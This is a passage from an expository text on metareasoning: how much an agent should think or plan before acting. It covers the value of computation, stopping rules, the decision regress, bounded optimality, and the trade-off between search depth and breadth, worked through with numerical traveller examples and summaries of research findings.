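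Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, already called their assumption "untenable in general", although their Othello program did well with it. An example from Callaway and colleagues suggests where the assumption causes problems. An emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and failing to evacuate a city that is then hit does great harm. One reassuring simulation may not be enough to call off an evacuation, while two or three might be, so each simulation looks worthless when judged on its own.

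How much an agent loses by following the one-step rule depends on the cost of thinking. Callaway and colleagues studied an agent that gathers samples of evidence and then predicts which of two outcomes will happen, winning a point if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. Apart from a limit of 29 samples, this is the traveller's problem with every gain and cost multiplied by four. They trained an agent to approximate the value of computation. At every cost for which the optimal policy took more than one sample, the trained agent earned between 7 and 36 per cent more than an agent following the one-step rule.

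They also worked out the exact value of computation and asked which simpler quantities predicted it. The benefit of a computation should lie between its one-step gain and the *value of perfect information*, which is how much the decision would improve if the agent learned everything relevant. For the traveller who has seen one failure, the range is 0 to 1/24. When each sample deducted 0.001 points, the value of perfect information had a larger weight in the prediction than the one-step gain (0.76 against 0.46). When each sample deducted 0.1 points, only the one-step gain had any weight. This agrees with the traveller's case, where an agent that follows the one-step rule does exactly what an optimal agent would do if c is 0.0125 or more (0.05 on the scale of the prediction task).

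The rule is also exact wherever returns diminish steadily. In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) consider an agent that refines its choice of action in rounds. If each round improves the choice by no more than the previous one, the agent should stop as soon as the next improvement is smaller than its cost. Language models revising code come close to this pattern. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) found that three models made most of their improvement in the first three or four rounds, while each further round cost about as much as the last.

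In planning, the first steps of thought often improve a decision only if later steps follow. Suppose three steps along a branch improve the decision by 0, 0 and 0.3 points, and each takes effort worth 0.05 points. An agent that evaluates each step separately never takes the first, though all three together bring a net gain of 0.15 points. Similarly, a traveller who looks only one day ahead on a mountain route and sees a dull town may reject the route and miss an attraction two days further on.

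Even when every round of thought carries the same penalty, the right amount of thought varies from one decision to the next. Salla and Stepputtis give an example with four equally likely situations. In three of them, one round of thought is enough to find a choice worth 1. In the fourth, the choice is worth a quarter after one round and gains a quarter with each further round, reaching 1 after four. If the penalty per round is less than a quarter, an ideal agent thinks for one round in the easy situations and four in the hard one. It averages 1.75 rounds and always makes a choice worth 1. An agent that uses the same average number of rounds but ignores the situation makes choices worth 55/64 on average, or about 0.86. The ideal agent knows which situation it is in, but a real agent has to find out, which may itself take thought.

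### How long thinking can go on paying

The value of perfect information also limits how long an optimal agent thinks. Hay and colleagues proved, for metalevel problems of this kind, that the agent's expected number of computations is at most that value divided by c. This is because thinking cannot improve the decision by more than perfect information would, and an optimal agent never expects to lose more from thinking than it gains.

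At best, simulations reveal the success rate exactly. A traveller who knew the rate would take the mountain route whenever the rate was above one half, and would get 0.625 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 1/8, so at c = 0.01 an optimal traveller runs at most 12.5 simulations on average.

Hay and colleagues also found a ceiling on the number of simulations, which rules out the rare, much longer cases that an average allows. After n simulations, the one-step gain is at most 1/(4(n + 3)), a value it reaches when the two routes are level. This limit falls as n grows because each new result shifts the expected success rate less than the one before. Once n reaches 1/(4c) − 3, the gain from then on cannot exceed the cost, whatever the results.

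The proof's last step is a theorem that stopping is optimal if an agent following the one-step rule would stop in its present state and in every state it could reach from there. It is not enough that the rule would stop in the present state, as the example of the traveller with one failure showed. The traveller should therefore never run more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 at c = 0.01.

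With a ceiling in place, the traveller's optimal policy is easy to find by working backwards from the 22nd simulation. It uses far fewer simulations than either bound suggests. At c = 0.01, the traveller should run two simulations and stop if the results agree. If they differ, the traveller should run two more and stop if those agree. If those also differ, the traveller should run a fifth and follow its result.

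| Strategy at c = 0.01 | Average number of simulations | Average value of the chosen route | Net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at once | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One-step rule | 1 | 0.583 | 0.573 |
| Optimal policy | 2.8 | 0.605 | 0.577 |
| Always run 22 simulations | 22 | 0.620 | 0.400 |

Running all 22 simulations regardless of the results is much worse than not thinking at all. The one-step rule loses the traveller less than 0.005 points here, but its disadvantage grows as the penalty for thinking, c, shrinks. An agent that follows the rule always stops after one simulation and never gets beyond 0.583, whereas the optimal policy approaches 0.625 as c approaches zero.

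Other problems have no ceiling. Suppose the traveller knows that the mountain connections work either one time in three or two times in three, and that both rates are equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the odds in favour of the better rate are 2^(s − f), so only the difference between s and f matters. At c = 0.005, for example, it is best to keep simulating until successes or failures lead by two. If the score is level, the next two simulations leave it level again with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues print 1/3). The chance of a long run of such ties shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. On average the traveller stops after 3.6 simulations.

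Roughly one time in 660, the traveller runs 18 or more simulations at a total cost of at least 0.09, which exceeds the value of perfect information here (1/12, or about 0.083). Continuing still makes sense each time the score is level, because the cost of earlier simulations can't be recovered and the prospects are exactly as good as they were at the beginning.

Equal numbers of successes and failures mean different things in the two versions of the problem. After 25 of each, a traveller who began with all success rates equally likely can be fairly sure that the mountain route is worth about 0.5. The choice of route then hardly matters, and at c = 0.005 they should stop. A traveller who knows the rate is either one third or two thirds has learned nothing about which it is from the same 50 results, and should continue.

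### Why computations can't be ranked one at a time

A convenient way for an agent to choose its next computation is to score each one based only on the option it concerns, then perform the one with the highest score. John Gittins proved in 1979 that a procedure like this is optimal for certain problems in which the agent collects a reward from every option it tries. Hay and colleagues showed by a counterexample that it can fail when the agent only thinks about the options instead of trying them.

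Their example has three options, which could be three routes. Route A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, route B is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and route C has a known value. Finding out the exact value of either A or B subtracts 0.2 from the result. The table gives the expected net result of each first step, if the agent continues optimally.

| Known value of route C | Examine A first | Examine B first | Choose at once |
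|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.0125 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1375 | 1.2 | 1 |

The value of C determines which computation to perform first, even though neither computation reveals anything about C. B looks best at the start, with an average of 1. If C is worth 0, a bad result for B would not by itself make the agent give it up, because B would still be worth 0.25, which is more than C and more than A's average. A good result for A would make the agent switch to A. If C is worth 1, a bad result for B becomes useful because the agent can switch to C. A score for B's computation that depends only on B cannot capture this change. The one-step rule ranks the two computations correctly in both cases because it compares every possible result with the best alternative.

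Hay and colleagues proved that, for any state of belief, if any values of a known alternative make more thought worthwhile, those values form a single unbroken range that includes the value of the best other option. Thinking is thus worth most when the choice is close. With c = 0.01, a first simulation of the mountain route is worth running if the coast route is worth between about 0.35 and 0.65. Allowing for a second simulation widens the range to at least 0.3 to 0.7. If the coast route were worth 0.95, it would be best to take it without running any simulations.

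Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise between the one-step rule and the full problem, called the *blinkered* policy. The agent considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time, and treats the best of the other options as fixed. For the traveller, who has only one uncertain route, this policy is optimal. In a test with 25 options of unknown success rate, the blinkered policy clearly did better than the alternatives they tried. The one-step rule's performance stopped improving as the penalty for each simulation fell, because the agent soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

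### Information and decision value

Ho and colleagues used bits to measure how much thinking a plan takes. An agent could also measure the benefit of thinking in bits, and choose the computation that is expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) examines when this works.

For one kind of task, the one-step gain of a computation exactly equals the information it brings. In this kind of task, the agent's final decision is a forecast that gives a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. The expected loss is then the agent's remaining uncertainty, so a computation lowers the expected loss by as much as it lowers the uncertainty. A weather forecaster scored this way should always seek the most informative measurement, if all measurements cost the same.

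Choosing a route is a different task, because some uncertainties barely affect how well the trip goes. Suppose the traveller has to guess two unrelated things about a ferry crossing. The first is which side of the boat will have the better view. Both sides are equally likely, and a wrong guess loses 1 point. The second is whether the ferry will run. It fails to run one day in ten, and a wrong guess either way loses 100 points.

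| What the traveller finds out | Information gained | Average loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Which side has the better view | 1 bit | 0.5 points |
| Whether the ferry runs | 0.47 bits | 10 points |

An agent that maximised information would investigate the view, although the other computation is worth twenty times as much. Tuisov's proof uses two yes-or-no questions of this form. In the less uncertain question, the unlikely answer has probability q. The other question is evenly balanced, and a mistake about it loses ε times as much as a mistake about the first. Choosing by information then achieves a fraction ε/(2q) of the available one-step gain. In this example ε is 0.01 and q is 0.1, which gives 1/20. For a fixed q, the fraction approaches zero as ε shrinks, so the most informative computation can be almost worthless for the decision.

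Counting only information about the best decision doesn't solve the problem in this example. The view and the ferry together determine the best decision, so both computations reveal part of it, even though one is about something that hardly matters. The agent has to know how bad each mistake would be, and a count of bits leaves that out.

In the other direction there is a guarantee. If the loss depends only on the unknown quantity in question and never exceeds L, the one-step gain of a computation is at most

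L × √(I/2)

where I is the information in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. When the worst possible mistake costs 100 points, a computation expected to bring 0.02 nats can improve an immediate decision by no more than 10 points. An agent can use this to dismiss computations that would tell it very little, but the bound gives no help in choosing among informative ones.

A computation with no one-step gain can be dismissed only if the agent acts straight afterwards. Tuisov points out that expanding a node may reveal little of use and still be worth doing, because it opens up positions that the agent could not examine before. Another common shortcut, choosing the computation with the highest ratio of gain to cost, is not generally optimal either. A computation that gains 2 points for a cost of 1 has a better ratio than one that gains 10 for a cost of 6, but if the agent can perform only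 one of them, choosing the first leaves it with 1 point instead of 4.

All these calculations also require the agent to predict the results of computations it has not yet performed, and if it predicts poorly, it may rank those computations wrongly. After 50 evenly divided simulations, the traveller had reason to stop under only one of the two sets of starting beliefs. If the connections really work either one time in three or two times in three, a traveller who starts out thinking every rate equally likely will stop at that point, convinced that the choice no longer matters, even though the mountain route is a sixth of a point better or worse than the coast.

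## Whether choosing how much to plan defeats itself

Finding the traveller's best stopping policy required proving that 22 simulations are enough, then calculating backwards through every combination of results. A traveller at the bus stop would not have time to do this. The calculation subtracts c for each simulation but nothing for the work of finding the policy. This omission leads to the old objection that an agent deciding how much to think must also think about that decision.

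### The regress

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, met the problem at least twice. In 1954 he considered the proverb "look before you leap". Taken to its limit, the proverb would require people to choose one policy for their whole lives in advance, and Savage remarked that nobody can plan even a picnic that way. He proposed analysing "small worlds", simplified problems that leave out most of what could matter, but he had no general rule for choosing one. In 1967 he imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under expected utility theory, this person should act on everything that follows from what they know, and so should calculate the digit even if that costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, by the economist Barton Lipman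 (1991), starts from this question.

The argument for a paradox has four premises:

1. If thinking is costly, an agent acts rationally only if it has first weighed how much thought the decision deserves.
2. Weighing this is also thinking, and it is also costly.
3. The agent must therefore first have weighed how much weighing to do, and so on at every level.
4. No agent can complete an endless series of weighings before it acts.

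It follows that an agent whose thinking takes time or effort never acts rationally. Few people accept this conclusion. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, the philosopher Hanti Lin points out that in daily life we do stop at some finite level. Lin sees the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop there.

A version of the regress arises in economic theory. Economists often explain imperfect choices by supposing that better ones take too much effort, and then assume that people use the best decision procedure given that effort. But if people can't choose actions perfectly, it seems inconsistent to assume that they choose procedures perfectly.

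### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman's answer is meant for theorists. Suppose someone can take 100 dollars or gamble on a 500-digit number, winning nothing if the number is prime and 200 dollars if it isn't. The number determines the payoff, but a person looking at it doesn't know whether it is prime. Lipman treats this as ordinary uncertainty by letting the person believe that some logically impossible things are possible.

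The person now has more options than the original two, such as running a test for prime numbers on a computer. They may not know how long the test takes, so they could also buy a book on algorithms. Each round adds options, which bring new doubts. Lipman looked for a set of options D and a set of doubts S at which this process ends, where D contains every available way of reducing the doubts in S, and S contains every doubt about the options in D.

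An endless sequence of rounds doesn't always reach a fixed point. Someone could investigate a doubt from the first round, then one from the second, and so on forever, a procedure that becomes available only after all the rounds are in place. Lipman proved that continuing the sequence past every finite round, using the transfinite numbers of set theory, always reaches a fixed point. The ordinary sequence is enough if the number of steps of thought is capped, each step has finitely many possible results, and each draws on finitely many sources of doubt. An agent with a deadline and a finite memory seems to meet these conditions.

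At the fixed point there is no higher level to consider, and the person takes the option that looks best. Lipman therefore denies that the levels go on forever, and so rejects the charge of inconsistency. An economist can assume that people choose the best procedure *as they see it* without assuming that they are perfectly rational.

The result doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and it takes people's perceptions as given. Someone who wrongly believes that the prime test takes a year will accept the 100 dollars and still count as choosing optimally. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, also objects that the more levels a problem has, the less it resembles the ones people face. Lipman's defence is that the theorist goes through the levels and the agent doesn't have to. That seems right, but it doesn't help a traveller decide whether to keep thinking.

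Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser took a different formal approach in 1988. In later work along these lines, Mongin asked whether adding levels of deliberation eventually stops changing what the agent does. According to Thorstad, Mongin found a solution only where deliberation leads to the same action whatever the facts are, and such deliberation is usually irrational because it ignores evidence.

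### How hard it is to choose what to think about

Even the first level up can take a great deal of computation. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* studies three versions of the problem of allocating thought. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check.

In one example, a newspaper has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. It can save at most 2.5 units, by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With a sixth hour, it should instead spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this allocation problem is NP-hard even with no uncertainty. The difficulty comes from computations that achieve nothing until they have run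 for some time. If returns diminish from the start, the planner can give each further minute to whichever city gains most from it. Even without diminishing returns, a computer can solve the problem by filling in a table if the time divides into a few hundred whole minutes.

Uncertainty about what thinking will reveal makes the problem harder in another way. For example, a robot can dig at one of three sites or stay idle for a payoff of 1, but it has time to test only two sites.

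| Metal | Chance of finding it | Payoff if found | Time for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 units |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 units |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 units |

With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, since only gold could be better. Otherwise, it should test for copper. With many sites, choosing just the first test is NP-hard, even if each site allows at most one test and every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. The tests could also be steps of thought. When the agent has a limited number of tests to find out which state the world is in, the problem is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as the partly observed planning problems discussed earlier.

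The computer scientist Christopher Lin and colleagues reached a more encouraging result in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015). Their agent has a single planning program. At each moment it either runs one more instruction, while the world keeps changing, or takes the action that its current plan recommends. A Mars rover in the path of a sandstorm faces this choice. They proved that choosing optimally between thinking and acting, given the states of both the world and the program, is at most polynomially harder than running the planning program to the end.

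This doesn't contradict the hardness results. The rover decides only when to pause a fixed series of instructions, not which of many questions to think about. The theorem also measures difficulty against the planner's own running time, which may already be very long.

Lin and colleagues still call optimal control of thinking impractical. Their proof constructs the problem of how much to plan by running the planner until it finishes, so the rover might solve the whole planning problem just to find out whether to work on it. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance what its program will do at every step. And since deciding how much to plan takes appreciable time, the agent has to divide its time between that and planning, which starts the regress again.

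### Stopping without another calculation

An agent can avoid most of this work by accepting a rough answer. At c = 0.01, the traveller using the one-step rule scored less than 0.005 points below the optimum, so calculating the optimal policy is worthwhile only if the effort is worth less than that difference. When simulations take less effort, the gap is wider and a better policy justifies more calculation.

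Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, include the cost of deciding how long to think in the calculation itself. In one of their models, the value of an answer after t seconds of thought, net of all costs, is

1 − e^(−kt) − c(t + m)

where k is how fast the answer improves, c is now the cost of delay per second, and m is the time it takes to work out when to stop. The best stopping time is ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1, c = 0.04 and m = 0.01, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds. If delay costs twice as much, it should stop after 2.23 seconds. Working out when to stop takes a hundredth of a second, and at the original cost of delay this subtracts only 0.0004 from a net value of 0.23.

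Horvitz and Breese accept that deciding how much to plan has a cost, but deny that the agent must weigh that cost too. If it is small and fixed, the agent can simply accept it. This works only if the agent has roughly the right curve. If k is really 0.03, thinking isn't worthwhile at all, and an agent that thinks for 9.16 seconds ends up 0.13 points worse off than if it had acted at once.

An agent can also learn a stopping rule beforehand, or have one built in. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein 2023) describes how people and institutions adopt rules and presumptions to reduce the burden of deciding each case. For example, a traveller might have a rule of spending at most ten minutes on a booking. Following the rule requires no new weighing, so according to this reply, the premise that rational action always requires new weighing is false.

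A learned rule can do nearly as well as the best possible one. Callaway and colleagues trained a program to approximate the value of computation. It achieved 99.1 per cent of the best possible net result when choosing among two to five options, and 98.4 per cent when planning two or three steps ahead through a branching tree. They could not compare it with an optimum for trees of four or more steps, because computing one would have taken well over six hours.

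But learning doesn't guarantee a good rule. A standard deep-learning program practised the first task more than 200,000 times and averaged 0.58 points. The one-step rule averaged 0.60, and the rule that Callaway and colleagues' program had learned averaged 0.65.

They also counted the time spent choosing what to think about. In their tornado example, the emergency manager has 24 hours and one supercomputer, and each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. With 30 cities, choosing the next simulation took about three milliseconds. Even when they allowed 3.6 seconds for each choice, the manager could run at most one fewer simulation and still made better decisions than if the simulations had been divided evenly among the cities.

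The calculation left out training time, which is reasonable if the manager will use the rule many times. But somebody had to decide that the training was worthwhile, and the program needed an exact model of its own computations. A learned rule also doesn't indicate when the situation has changed too much for it to apply.

### Judging the design or the decision

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian moved the question from the agent to its design. In 1995 they defined a program as *bounded optimal* if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments the agent will face:

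l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that run on machine M

Here V is the expected utility that the program achieves on machine M in the class of environments E. V depends only on results, whether or not the program reasons about its own reasoning. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be best. One example is a mail-sorting machine that has to read the postcode on each letter before a deadline. The designer works out which recognition routines to run and in what order, and the machine runs them without calculating whether they are worth the time.

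This definition also allows an agent to be rational without having weighed its own thinking. It gives no method for finding the best program, and the designer's time is limited too. But the designer's effort can at least improve how millions of letters are handled, while a traveller's effort on a single trip helps only with that trip.

A program that does best on average can still make bad decisions in particular cases. Thorstad describes a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. The traveller rejects an excellent $100 room six miles away and later books a barely adequate one. On a common view in bounded rationality research, the booking was rational because a sensible procedure produced it. Thorstad disagrees, because a traveller who learned what had happened would probably want to change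 the booking.

Thorstad holds that a booking is rational if it is the best booking, and that a procedure is rational if it is the best procedure after counting the effort of using it. The two judgements can differ, and neither depends on an endless series of higher-level judgements. An agent faces only the levels at which it can choose, and at a high enough level the best choice may be to do nothing.

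This removes the paradox, but it doesn't help a traveller in the middle of a search decide whether to continue. Satisficing, or settling for a good enough option, only partly helps with that decision. Jon Elster proposed it as a way to end the regress, but Thorstad objects that a satisficer still has to choose an aspiration level, an order of search and a way of revising the level. A learned or built-in rule can supply all three, so it is the most useful reply for the agent itself, provided the rule suits the situation.

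### Computing strategies in advance and teaching them

The person who designs a planning strategy can also be different from the person who uses it. Researchers have used computers to find good planning strategies and then taught those strategies to people, who can use them without repeating the calculation.

Consul and colleagues did this with a flight-planning game. Players choose a route to one of ten destinations, four to six flights away, and can pay $1 to click on an airport and see the profit or loss of flying there. Profits and losses vary more the further away the airport is. A player following the computed strategy checks destinations until they find a good enough one, then works backwards from it and drops a route as soon as they see a large loss.

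The researchers assigned 168 people to four groups, excluded seven who hardly clicked, and compared average scores over 15 test rounds. People who watched ten demonstrations of the strategy for the full game averaged 204 points per round, while those who only practised averaged 177. A third group received feedback on each click in a smaller game with three steps and six destinations, and averaged 167. The fourth group watched demonstrations from a two-destination version and did no better than the practice group. The third and fourth groups trained on smaller games because the older tutoring methods couldn't compute strategies for the full one, so some of their disadvantage may come from training on a different task.

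The improvement over practice was statistically reliable but modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations. In a second experiment, each route contained an airport with a one-in-ten chance of an extreme loss. The strategy for this task is to choose a destination, check the risky airport on the way, and switch destinations if the loss is there. Demonstrations again improved people's decisions.

Computed strategies can be hard for people to understand, so Skirzyński and colleagues wrote a program that turns them into short flowcharts. In three experiments, each with a different kind of decision problem, the flowcharts improved people's planning and decisions. In a fourth, the flowcharts helped more than training with feedback on performance.

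All these tasks have clear rules, and the researchers knew how the rewards varied before they computed a strategy. Consul and colleagues report earlier evidence that people can apply a taught strategy to new problems with a similar structure. On a real trip, people also have to recognise which structure the problem has.

### Do good heuristics need optimisation?

Gerd Gigerenzer and others who study *ecological rationality* doubt that people need to optimise in this way. On their view, a simple rule is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. They think people have a toolbox of such rules and don't calculate the best trade-off between effort and accuracy. Simple rules may beat complex ones even when thinking takes no time or effort. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of optimising investments with dividing the money equally.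 None did consistently better than equal division on new data, because the methods had to estimate many quantities from limited records and the errors outweighed the gains from optimising.

This is a good argument against assuming that more calculation always helps, but a weaker one against resource-rational analysis, which can also favour the simple rule once it allows for estimation errors. Consul and colleagues' strategy of settling on a destination and working backwards is a simple rule that they found by optimisation. A toolbox also needs some way of matching rules to situations, which again raises the question of how to decide how to decide.

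Iris van Rooij and colleagues object to both camps that a theory can't be right as it stands if it attributes to people a computation that would take any realistic mind far too long on problems of ordinary size. Saying that people only approximate the best answer may not help, since approximating it can also be intractable. Saying that learning or evolution found the strategy may not help either. Maria Otworowska, van Rooij and others argued in 2018 that adapting a toolbox of heuristics to its environment is intractable in general.

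Resource-rational researchers can reply that the optimum is a benchmark and that people needn't compute it. People then wouldn't have to solve impossible problems, but the reply doesn't explain why their behaviour should come close to the benchmark. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience which computations are worthwhile. That could still happen in familiar environments even though the general problem is computationally hard, but a full explanation would have to identify what makes those environments easy enough to learn.

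For a few problems, researchers know what makes it easier to choose how much to plan. Dividing time among tasks is easy when each extra minute on a task always adds less than the one before. In planning, Consul and colleagues simplified the search for strategies by assuming that people choose a destination before they plan the route. With this and other simplifications, the largest problem they could handle within eight hours grew from 36 locations to 540. In a test with two destinations, the resulting strategy earned less than the unrestricted one, but the gap was under 5 per cent when destinations varied in value at least as much as the routes to them. The gap rose to 10 per cent when destinations varied only about a third as much as the routes.

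## How far to look before relying on an estimate

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead has to rely on a heuristic estimate of whatever comes later. How far ahead it should look therefore depends on how good that estimate is.

### One tree, two estimates

Suppose a trip lasts three days, with two options each morning. The table gives the points for each leg, but only for the better option on the third day.

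| First day | Second day | Third day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, 5 | Harbour, 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Coast, 5 | Island, 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Mountain, 3 | Valley, 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Mountain, 3 | Pass, 2 | 9 | 14 |

One traveller counts every day beyond the planning depth as zero. Another uses a guidebook that estimates the value of the rest of the trip after each stop. Its estimates are 6 after the coast (the true value is 5) and 9 after the mountain (11). For the later stops, they are 2 after the harbour (1), 2 after the island (2), 3 after the valley (2) and 8 after the pass (9).

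| Planning depth in days | Node expansions | Coast and mountain, later days counted as zero | Coast and mountain, with the guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 and 3 | 11 and 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 and 7 | 11 and 13 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 and 14 | 10 and 14 |

The traveller without a guidebook must search the whole tree to avoid choosing the coast and losing four points. The traveller with the guidebook chooses the mountain after expanding one node. The guidebook is wrong about most of the stops, but the choice depends only on how it ranks the two roads, and it ranks them correctly.

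If no estimate is wrong by more than e points and the planner discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, then after a search of d steps no option's value is wrong by more than γ^d × e, because the estimate is multiplied by γ^d. The option that looks best can then be at most 2γ^d × e worse than the true best, if the planner chooses well afterwards. With γ = 0.9, halving this bound takes seven more steps of search, which requires about 128 times as many node expansions in a tree with two options per step. Halving the error of the estimate also halves the bound. Without discounting, searching deeper doesn't improve the bound unless the estimates are more accurate further down the tree.

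### Planning first, then habit

Experience is one source of estimates. A commuter who often changes trains at the same station knows roughly how the rest of the journey goes without picturing it. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this scheme *plan-until-habit*. The planner simulates k steps, adds up their rewards, and then adds the value that past experience has attached to what follows:

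Q(s, a) ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k Q_habit(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the last state the planner simulates and a′ is an action there. If k is zero, the planner acts purely from habit, and if k reaches the end of the problem, it plans everything. Studies of the two-step task usually treat habit and planning as separate systems whose values people average. In plan-until-habit, the planner instead uses habit values for the part of each plan it doesn't simulate. This can't be seen in the two-step task, because the first choice allows only pure habit or complete planning.

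Keramati and colleagues therefore added a step. Players made two choices in a row, each of which led to its usual result 70 per cent of the time and to a different one otherwise. Every trial ended in one of four places, and only one of them held a point. The point stayed there for about five trials and then moved. After finding it, players with different planning depths should make different first choices on the next trial:

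| The two transitions on the rewarded trial | Habit (0 steps) | Plan-until-habit (1 step) | Full planning (2 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, unusual | Repeat | Repeat | Switch |
| Unusual, usual | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual, unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A full planner aims for the place where the point was, while a player who looks one step ahead aims for the halfway state they passed through on the way there, because that state now has a higher learned value.

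Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit, with no pure habit, best explained the first choices. The hurried group relied more on plan-until-habit and less on full planning. When these players cut their plans short, they used learned values to estimate the rest. The first choice never earned anything by itself, so without those values they would have had no reason to prefer either option.

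The groups were small, and one comparison didn't fit the pattern, since the signs of plan-until-habit were no stronger in the hurried group after trials without a point. The experiment also can't show that people *chose* a smaller depth by weighing speed against accuracy, because with 0.7 seconds, some may just have run out of time.

### When to extend the tree, and where

A planner that takes its estimates from habit still has to decide which branch to extend and when to stop. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) derives a rule for these decisions by applying the one-step rule to plan-until-habit.

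Each route in the tree has an estimated total μ, made up of its simulated rewards and a learned value for the rest. The learned value is uncertain, with standard deviation σ. After d simulated steps, discounting has reduced its contribution to the uncertainty of the total to γ^d × σ. Call this remaining uncertainty u. One more step reduces it to γu, and in the process the estimated total moves up or down by an unpredictable amount with variance (1 − γ²)u². The value of extending route i is then

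E[max(μ_i*, best other route)] − best route now

where μ_i* is the route's estimated total after the extension. The cost is the time an extension takes, multiplied by the average reward the agent earns per unit of time. The agent extends the route with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost, and otherwise acts.

For example, suppose γ is 0.95 and the best route is worth 10 points. A second route has an estimated value of 8 points, with an uncertainty of 10. Looking one step further along the second route would change its estimate with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Because the new estimate might exceed 10, the extra step is worth about 0.49 points. If the second route began with a heavy loss and had an estimated value of 0, the extra step would be worth less than a thousandth of a point.

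This explains why, in an experiment that Quentin Huys and colleagues published in 2012, people tended to stop exploring a branch once they met a large loss on it, even when large gains lay beyond. Huys and colleagues attributed this behavior to a reflex, but Sezener and colleagues' simulated planner, which had no such reflex, also dropped the branch more often as the loss grew.

The rule also predicts that agents gradually shift from planning to habit with practice. As learned values become more certain, an agent gains less by extending the tree, so it plans less deeply. Time pressure also makes planning shallower because it limits the number of extensions, which fits Keramati and colleagues' results.

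The comparison with people tests only part of the rule. In their simulations, Sezener and colleagues set the number of extensions or drew it at random, so the planner decided where to extend the tree but never whether another extension was worth the computation. When the sequences of choices were short, the simulated planner also found the best sequence more often than people did. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people may stop planning sooner than they have to.

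Under the variance formula, extending the tree is worth nothing if γ is 1, meaning that the agent cares equally about every day. This is because extensions help in the formula only by pushing the uncertain estimate further into a discounted future. In chess, looking further also helps because many positions are easier to judge near the end of the game. Sezener and colleagues mention this benefit but leave it out of their calculations.

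More recently, *How Habit Learning Guides Planning* proposed that habit learning itself determines which futures people explore and how far.

### A few long routes or many short ones

A planner with a fixed amount of thought can also use it to consider more options instead of looking further ahead. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, studied this choice in a tree with endless levels and endless options at each. The planner has a fixed number of samples, and each reveals the value of one node. A node is worth 1 with probability p and otherwise has a negative value, set so that the average is zero. The planner has to place all its samples before seeing any results, and then follows the path with the highest total.

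With six samples and p = 1/2, where a bad node is worth −1, the alternatives are easy to calculate.

| Use of six samples | Average total of the best path |
|---|---|
| Six options for the first step | 0.97 |
| Two options for the first step, and two after each of them | 1.19 |
| Two separate paths of three steps | 0.94 |
| One path of six steps | 0 |

Checking six options for the first step almost guarantees finding a good one, but the planner can't gain more than one point from that step. Checking two options at each of two steps gives it two chances to choose well. Checking a single long path doesn't help, because the planner has no alternatives to choose between.

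For p = 1/2, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote found that a planner that must use the same number of branches at every node does best with two, whatever the number of samples. Three branches did much worse. But even a two-branch tree widens quickly, so 1,000 samples reach only nine levels down. A planner that can vary the number of branches does better by branching once or twice near the start and then following each path without branching. With 1,000 samples, two paths of 500 steps yield about 12.6 points on average, more than any nine-step path could.

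Broad search is better when good nodes are rare and samples are few. With p = 0.01 and six samples, the planner has a 5.9 per cent chance of finding at least one good node, however it arranges them. It is very unlikely to find two on the same path, so searching deeper helps little, and a deeper path takes it through more nodes it knows to be bad. Sampling six first steps yields 0.049 points on average, compared with 0.039 for the two-by-two arrangement. The difference is small because neither arrangement can gain much.

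The model favours depth because rewards add up along the path and the planner has no informative estimate of what lies beyond its samples. A traveller with a good guidebook has such an estimate, and so gains less from simulating day nine. With γ above 0.9, two branches remained about the best, but with much stronger discounting broad search was better because distant rewards hardly counted. Since the planner places its samples all at once, the result applies best to decisions with slow feedback, such as funding research projects. It applies less well to a traveller who learns on the first call that the island hotels are full and can use the remaining calls to try elsewhere.

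### When the world model is wrong

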